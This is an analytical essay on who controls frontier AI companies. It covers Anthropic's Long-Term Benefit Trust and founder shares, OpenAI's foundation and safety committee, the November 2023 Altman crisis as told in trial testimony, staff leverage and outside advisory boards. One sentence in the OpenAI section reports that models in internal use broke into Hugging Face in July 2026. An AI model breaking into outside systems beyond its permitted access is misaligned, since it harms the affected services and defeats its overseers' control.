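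Some companies also let a special body decide certain matters. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's social mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Unilever later got around them. In 2021 the independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever objected, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. So it helps to check whether the owner could bypass such a body by another route, such as a contract.

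Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This status does not change who elects the directors, and only shareholders can sue them for neglecting their duties. It therefore does not put the public in charge, though people sometimes treat it as if it did.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

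Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share, two of which consist of a single share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the Class T share and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

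| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
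| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. The board has seven seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the trust elects four directors, while Class F and Class A holders elect Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and board chair), and one more person.

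*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's majority to the founders' majority, or comparing their sizes, because the two apply to different votes. The founders cannot outvote the trustees on the trust's four seats, and the trustees have no vote on the other three seats or on a general proposal that the board puts to shareholders.

The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and proxies. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

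Some founders have authority in several places. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, has another. If Kaplan still holds that post, both people who judge whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate belong to Founder LLC, and one of them is on the board that receives their judgement.

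The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees in 2023, and under the rules it announced then, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only Shah remains of the original five, who also included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters if the trustees ever have to judge a technical dispute between the company's leaders and its safety staff.

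A nominating committee proposes some of the candidates for the board. KSL reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the committee doesn't have to consist only of independent directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She may therefore influence who is considered for some seats, though the trustees still decide whom to elect to the seats they fill.

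### What the trustees cannot do directly

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit points out that they exercise their authority through the board seats they control. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they do not approve Claude's releases or set its rules. If they thought a planned release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace enough directors to get a board that would. Either could take longer than the company needs to release a model.

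Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect its Long-Term Benefit Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to deal mainly with long-range issues, such as whether leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the original design also gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. The notice gives them time to object but does not let them veto those actions.

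Anthropic's safety policy does give the trust something closer to one, because some Risk Reports need the trust's approval. But the company can revise that policy more easily than its charter.

With a majority of four to three, the trust's directors lose a vote if one of them sides with the other three. The trustees can replace the dissenter afterwards, but the board may already have acted. Gioino, writing before the prospectus came out, reported that some board decisions need more than a simple majority, which would make it even harder for the trust's directors to act alone.

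Still, four directors are enough to dismiss a chief executive by simple majority. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. The trust did not yet elect a majority of the board. Now that it does, his assurance is harder to reconcile with the documents, unless he meant that the company's directors would have stronger reasons not to try.

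A chief executive might keep some power after being dismissed by the board. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. A founder dismissed without cause would therefore seem to keep one of the seven votes.

### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

Critics have argued for years that the trust may be powerless. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that it expected to make most changes to the trust with the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without their consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic did not give the percentages in that announcement. The critics reasoned that if a few large investors could reach them, the trustees could do only what those investors tolerated, and even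 the threat of a vote could keep the trustees quiet.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, see the same provision as a strength. Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable because trustees who fear removal will back off before they do the company serious harm. Both sides agree that shareholders could restrain the trust, but they disagree about whether that is good. The answer depends largely on whether one worries more about reckless companies or reckless trustees.

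The prospectus answers part of the criticism. The trust now has authority over a majority of the board, and Lichtenberg reports that this authority has no expiry date. Outside investors also look much less threatening than before, because Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares and public investors have a minority of the general votes however many shares they buy.

But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trustees have more to fear from the people they are supposed to oversee than from outside investors. The founders would need the employees' help, which gives the trust some protection, though perhaps not much in a crisis, since OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. Anyone assessing the trust can check the amendment clauses in the charter and the trust agreement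 for which classes vote, what majority they need and when the trustees must consent.

The balance would change if the founders left. Once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, and Class A shareholders elect the directors the trust does not choose. According to KSL, the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so those shareholders could not replace all their directors in one year. The trust would keep its majority, which is why Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic eventually. That could be decades away, as all seven founders are still at the company.

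### OpenAI's foundation and its committee

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI then turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its right to appoint every director, though it owned only about a quarter of the company's equity at the time. On paper, the foundation has more control over OpenAI than the Long-Term Benefit Trust has over Anthropic.

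But the foundation and the company are not very separate. Gioino reports that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so when the foundation evaluates the company's directors, most of its own directors are judging themselves. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board. Fried also argues that its members have about as much legal freedom as the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. He thinks they probably won't do anything drastic soon, but a control structure has to work for decades, and nobody knows who their successors will be.

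State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring. Under the terms it agreed with them, the foundation can appoint and remove directors. On safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Fried thinks that if the structure lowered the price investors would pay in a public offering, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general therefore have some say over changes to OpenAI's rules.

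The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over a model. It can reverse the leadership's decisions, require extra safeguards, and halt a release even if the model meets the company's criteria. Its chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, which makes the overlap between the two boards a little less worrying. Nothing in Anthropic's prospectus gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a comparable power over a single release.

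The committee's power is mainly a veto, and it depends on information from the staff whose work the committee checks. The agreed terms mention halting releases, but the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal use. A good question for OpenAI is whether the committee could have stopped those tests under its wider power to require safeguards.

Critics have also noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried doubts that this matters much while the foundation keeps its veto over safety. That seems right, since a change in who can block a release usually deserves more attention than a change in how a company describes its purpose.

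### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

Meta and SpaceX offer the best evidence for a single decision point. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. He can therefore decide who sits on the board, which appoints the chief executive, a position he holds himself. No trust or foundation elects any of the directors, and he doesn't need the agreement of a group of co-founders. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California, so anyone relying on the exact percentages should check the latest filing.

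Other shareholders can still complain. Activists tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times. The activists may have been right about the risk to the company, but they could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed.

Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI, because his shares carry extra votes. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's recent public offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan, which spreads it among seven people. If Musk wanted xAI to train a model that its safety staff opposed, they would have no obvious body inside the company to appeal to. His voting power does not show how often he makes such decisions himself. He also runs Tesla, and he cannot be involved in every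 decision about training data.

Google DeepMind differs because it is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no public shareholders of its own. Its leaders have the authority that Alphabet gives them. Alphabet's executives can change the laboratory's budget or leadership, and Alphabet's board can replace those executives. The safety councils in Google DeepMind's framework are also internal and have no equivalent of the Class T share.

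Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a little over half of Alphabet's votes between them, through shares with ten votes each. Together they can win any ordinary shareholder vote, but neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders can decide the vote if the two disagree. The person with the final say over Google DeepMind might therefore be a laboratory head, an Alphabet executive or one of the two founders, depending on how far up the company a dispute goes.

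### What a majority of the votes is worth

Suppose Anthropic's shareholders cast 1,000 votes on a proposal that needs a simple majority. Founder LLC has 501 votes and the other shareholders have 499 combined. The proposal passes if Founder LLC votes yes and fails if it votes no. The other 499 votes can't change the result, no matter how many shareholders hold them. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

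If a proposal needed two thirds of the votes, or 667 in this example, Founder LLC could block it alone but would need another 166 votes to pass it. A shareholder with 50.1% therefore may not control everything, which is one reason to check what majority each kind of decision requires.

The founders also have to agree on how to use their 501 votes. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, although some decisions need more. Under majority rule, a founder's vote changes the result only when the other six split three against three, because otherwise at least four of them already agree. Six founders can vote yes or no in 64 (2⁶) possible patterns, and 20 of these are even splits, so each founder is decisive in about 31% of the patterns. This count is the basis of the Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power.

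Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but if one left, the remaining six would split evenly in 20 of their 64 possible voting patterns. Lichtenberg reports that when the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. Public investors' votes make no difference while the founders agree, but in a tie they could decide the matter, along with the votes from any Class A shares the founders still own.

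The 31% measures each founder's voting rights and assumes that all 64 patterns are equally likely. Colleagues rarely vote that independently. Suppose, for illustration, that Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted the same way. The pair would be decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five could vote, or about 63%. Each of the other five would be decisive in only 8 of 32, or 25%, even though every founder would still have one vote.

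The calculation also leaves out whatever happens before a vote. If one founder persuades five others over dinner and the seven then vote six to one, no single vote is decisive, because the result would be the same if any one of them had switched. Yet the persuader may have settled the matter. Finding out would require knowing how the other five had meant to vote before dinner.

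## Testing the paper against decisions that were fought over

When everyone involved in a decision wants the same result, an outsider can't tell which of them had the power to make it happen. If a company's board, chief executive and largest investor all favour releasing a model, the release goes ahead whichever of them is in charge. When they disagree, the outsider can see whose refusal the others had to respect.

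A single fight can still mislead, because a party may lose through bad tactics rather than weakness, and the people involved usually describe events in their own favour. The evidence is unusually good for the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days, because many of the people involved later had to answer questions under oath. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the case went to trial in April 2026. The lawsuit also made private emails and text messages public. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, warns that the exhibits are a partial selection meant to support Musk's claims.

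### What the board could lawfully do

At the start of that week OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The independent directors, who held no shares in it, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The board governed the whole organisation, including its for-profit subsidiary. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director in writing, without a meeting or warning, so four votes were enough. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and on a board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

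Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. A 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. GeekWire's account of that veto does not mention the choice of OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have contacted him before the dismissal. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he cited Microsoft's position as OpenAI's largest investor and partner, not a contractual right.

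Nobody had the formal authority to stop OpenAI's old board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion.

### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he recalls that an independent director, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his complaints. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying persistently and setting executives against one another, drawing largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent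 it to the independent directors in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. The secrecy that protected the plan also prevented the directors from finding out how staff and investors would react.

On Thursday 16 November the directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. The next day she warned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) gives the vote to remove Altman as 4–0. OpenAI (2023) explained publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman as their chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole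 horde" of staff had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By the evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready to file on Monday morning for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft calculated that taking on the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. If all of the roughly 770 employees had moved, that would have been about $32 million each.

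The directors looked for other ways out and met people from Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about it, and the merger would probably have needed Microsoft's consent. Meanwhile Murati, the board's own choice as interim chief executive, exchanged messages with Altman. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

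OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission, a view he disagreed with.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

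The staff sent their letter on Monday. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that more than 700, about nine in ten, signed it. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman return, and said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that they also objected to the replacement of Murati, so the board's attempt to regain control on Sunday had given them another grievance. Sutskever, himself a director, signed the letter, which left three directors opposed to the staff.

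Tuesday's bargaining was about who would join the new board. Altman texted candidates' names to Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott gave one a "Strong strong no". Altman then proposed former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo from the old board. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Summers, but Altman accepted the risk. OpenAI announced his return that night.

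GeekWire describes Microsoft's part in the selection as close to a "shadow veto". The people Microsoft rejected did not join the board, but the public copy of the messages hides their names, so an outsider can't tell whether they would have joined otherwise. Summers joined despite Smith's objection. This four-person text thread is probably the closest thing in the public record to "the room", though it did not include the old directors, who still had to agree to the result.

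| Party | Authority to choose the chief executive | What it could do | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Full | Keep Altman out and see whether the staff really left | Altman's agreement to an investigation, and a seat for D'Angelo |
| Staff | None | Leave together | Altman's return, but not the resignation of every director |
| Microsoft | None | Hire everyone who left | A stable partner and a say over new directors, but no vote on the board |
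| Other investors | None | Press for Altman's return and put off a planned share sale | An intact company, and the share sale |

### What the witnesses disagree about

Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return. According to The Indian Express, McCauley said that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been". Both could be telling the truth, since a large investor can make a preference clear without demanding anything. Nadella also feared that the staff would go to Google or Musk, which gave him his own motive for the job offer. Whatever he intended, the offer made it much easier for the staff to leave.

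The witnesses and the later review also give different reasons for the dismissal. Toner said there was no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman had also created an environment that did not favour the safe development of AI. WilmerHale, however, found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

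These accounts overlap. McCauley testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Part-time directors learn about a model's safety mostly from the people who run the company, so losing trust in those people is a safety problem even if no particular model looks dangerous.

Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty, telling the jury that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* quotes him calling the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked if he always told the truth, he answered that there had surely been times in his life when he had not, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the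 board had dismissed him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. This criticism of the board is fair, but the new board commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

Hardly any of the witnesses were neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Altman was a defendant, as was Microsoft, which Nadella runs. Their testimony is most convincing where it goes against their interests, as when Murati criticised Altman's honesty but said she had still wanted him to stay.

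### ChatGPT and the internal safety board

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody had told them beforehand and that they found out from screenshots on Twitter. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, who was then on the board, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

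Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release itself. His explanation is plausible, since few people expected ChatGPT to have 100 million users within two months. But it also means that OpenAI's managers decided whether the release was important enough to bring to the board. Although the directors had authority over the whole company, they couldn't use it on a decision they didn't know about.

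Altman launched ChatGPT without telling OpenAI's directors, but two months later, in January 2023, he consulted Microsoft, an investor with no board seat, about when to start charging for it. Nadella had asked when that would happen, and Altman asked whether he had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella said that sooner was best.

The other complaint concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. The company had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Harrison Dupré, in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip that review. A lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, and she said no.

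This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Sutskever made the same accusation in a memo, but he had heard it from Murati and never checked it with Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned. Under questioning, he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed the review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Musk's lawyer went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released the model with no safety review. An expert witness then gave an opinion that assumed this was true, so the opinion isn't evidence for it.

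*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, tells a similar story. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If she was right, the directors already had reason, a year before the crisis, to doubt what they were told about safety reviews. The best way to settle such a dispute is to ask for the reviewing body's own record of what it approved and when.

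### The verdict, and an earlier fight over control

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit project into a business. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that no evidence showed Musk had attached conditions to his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

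The nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. They found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled anyone or whether the directors were right to fire him, so the verdict neither clears him nor establishes the testimony against him as fact.

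The trial also covered a dispute from 2017, when OpenAI's founders realised they needed far more computing power and discussed forming a for-profit company. Musk, the main donor, had given $38 million and wanted a controlling stake. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task. When they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he suggested it might pass to his children. They refused his terms, and he left the board in early 2018. The others got their money from Microsoft in 2019, which illustrates that withholding money gives a funder much less power when someone else is willing to pay.

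### Did the guardians do too much?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, EIN Presswire's summary of their paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who favour Anthropic's "kill switch", argue that the crisis exposed a danger in OpenAI's design. They think the guardians of a company's mission may do too much. Guardians whom investors can't remove, and who lose nothing when the company loses value, have little reason to consider the harm a confrontation could do, so they may end up hurting investors and defeating their own mission. Fried and Reiter also accept the more usual worry that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all press for profit and the guardians gain nothing by resisting.

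Both things happened at Ben & Jerry's. Sales became permanent in the territory the directors had wanted to leave. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold their shares in it. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as the second case. They argue that its directors nearly wiped out the investors and may have left the company less safe, since several safety-minded researchers later left to found rivals. The investors avoided that loss, and those who held on did extremely well, as OpenAI's value rose from more than $80 billion before the dismissal to $852 billion by the time of the trial.

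There is more evidence for the claim about safety. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that their replacements did not have the same kind of safety experience. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team he had helped create to keep very powerful AI under control. Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher, resigned that month. TIME quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was also closing Campbell's team. But Campbell described a drift from research towards products over the years she worked there, so some of this would probably have happened without the crisis.

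The rival explanation is that the guardians failed because staff and investors held the real power. OpenAI's directors had about as much legal protection from investors as a company can give, yet they gave way within five days to people who had no vote. If this explanation is right, a kill switch would have given OpenAI's investors a formal right to do what they and the staff managed without one. Fried and Reiter can reply that fear of removal would have made the directors back off sooner, though that fear would presumably also deter directors from justified fights.

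Murati and Sutskever provide the best evidence for the rival explanation. Both thought Altman had been dishonest, and Murati had supplied much of the proof. Yet Murati wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever changed sides after Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to leave, because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Neither had come to think the complaints were false, but the threat changed what they were willing to do about them.

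That threat could work only on someone who wanted to keep the company. A director who held the view that Sutskever attributes to Toner could have let the staff leave. But Microsoft's offer weakened the case for holding out. The directors could have destroyed OpenAI without stopping or slowing its work, because if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have gone on building the same technology with no nonprofit board above them.

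Bad tactics also played a part. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Nadella said he could get no clear account of what Altman had done, and called the affair "amateur city". Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. The board might have kept some of the staff on its side if it had published its evidence on the first day. I doubt it would have kept enough, though, because Murati knew much of the evidence and still wanted Altman back.

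### When staff have leverage

OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by acting together, and Google's staff had won a narrower fight in 2018 with a much smaller share of the workforce. Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone video. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

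The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google went on working with the military in other areas, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons. The employees had won a decision about one contract and a policy that managers could later rewrite. Giving up the contract also cost Google little, because it was tiny beside the company's other business. A company that gives way to a twentieth of its staff over a small contract may still refuse them over its main product.

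The resignations of 2026 were about the main product. Jacob Coxon's three years in pretraining had given him skills of the kind hardest to replace. Sharma and Monalisa note that researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

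Both men drew attention to the risks, but no public evidence shows that either resignation stopped a training run or release. Amodei called for slower progress in the same month that Coxon left, but crediting Coxon for that would require evidence that Amodei would otherwise have kept quiet. The resignations also didn't remove the pressure from rivals that companies give as their reason for carrying on.

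Staff with scarce skills have little leverage if they leave one at a time. In 2023 the whole research staff was about to leave at once, and a rival had promised to cover most of what they would lose financially, including valuable shares.

People who object to the work itself find that kind of leverage harder to use. OpenAI's staff could threaten to do the same job at Microsoft, but someone who thinks every frontier AI company is moving too fast can't credibly threaten to join another one, and so can withhold only their own labour. Staff power may also work against caution, since its greatest success so far came when OpenAI's staff defeated the directors whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

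Anyone judging a new staff letter should find out how many of the signatories the company needs for its next model, whether they have said they will leave, who would hire them, and how much the company would lose by agreeing. These facts are more useful than the number of signatures.

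## Judging what outside advisers and evaluators can change

The influence of people who advise an AI company from outside depends on what they know and whether anyone with authority listens, so it is easy to exaggerate but also hard to rule out. They can't refuse to work, as employees can, or offer those employees jobs elsewhere, as an investor like Microsoft can.

### Four kinds of outsider

Companies use phrases like "outside experts" for people in very different positions. An advisory council is a standing group, often of professors and former officials, that meets a few times a year. The company picks the members, usually sets the agenda and pays any fees.

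Outside evaluators test a company's models or examine its procedures. The best known are METR and Apollo Research, which are independent research organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Companies choose which private evaluators get access. METR's policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses computing credits they provide. Accenture, which also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, is a consulting firm whose income comes from clients' fees.

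Some companies consult members of the public about how a model should behave. The company or a survey firm recruits them, typically pays them a small sum, and has no further dealings with them. Leaders also get advice from confidants whom nobody appoints, and there is rarely a record of what they said. For example, Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, held no post at OpenAI but advised Sam Altman during the crisis of November 2023.

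### Five tests of an adviser's weight

1. What do they see? An adviser who reads only a summary depends on whoever wrote it.
2. Do they see it before the decision? Afterwards they can improve the next decision at best.
3. May they publish without permission? If so, the company has to consider how customers, regulators and courts will react.
4. Who can dismiss them or stop paying them? Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recall, and the auditor signed its accounts.
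5. Must anyone answer them, or obey them? A duty to reply in writing is much weaker than a duty to comply, but it leaves a record.

Hardly any adviser passes the fifth test. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, comes closest. Meta agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts and to respond to its broader recommendations within 60 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI laboratory that described anyone outside the company as having the power to stop anything.

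The class teacher who steered the school trip away from the muddy farm would fail the last three tests, but might still have changed the destination. The tests measure only how hard an adviser would be to ignore, so they can't show whether a friendly leader chose to take the advice.

### Advisory councils

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council on the ethics of AI, which was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never met, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed its advice, and its members changed less than the employees who petitioned.

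The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted long enough for its influence to be judged. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. Few companies have followed their advisers' recommendation so publicly, but Axon gave up little, because it had not begun selling such a product. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, also cited the technology's limitations.

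In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned, and Axon suspended the project within days of announcing it.

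So Axon followed the board's advice once and overrode it once, though the board's formal powers had not changed. The resignations, along with widespread public criticism, probably helped to stop the drones, but the advisers who resigned could not use that pressure again. When police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition in December 2025, the people who had objected in 2019 could only comment from outside.

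In October 2025, OpenAI introduced an eight-member council on well-being and AI, mostly researchers on mental health and technology. The company said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the same day, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The Wall Street Journal later reported that council members unanimously opposed this plan when they discussed it with OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI kept the plan at first, then shelved it in March. The advisers may deserve some of the credit, but OpenAI also reportedly had trouble identifying under-age users and wanted to concentrate on other products. The council did badly on the second test because Altman had already told the public what OpenAI would do.

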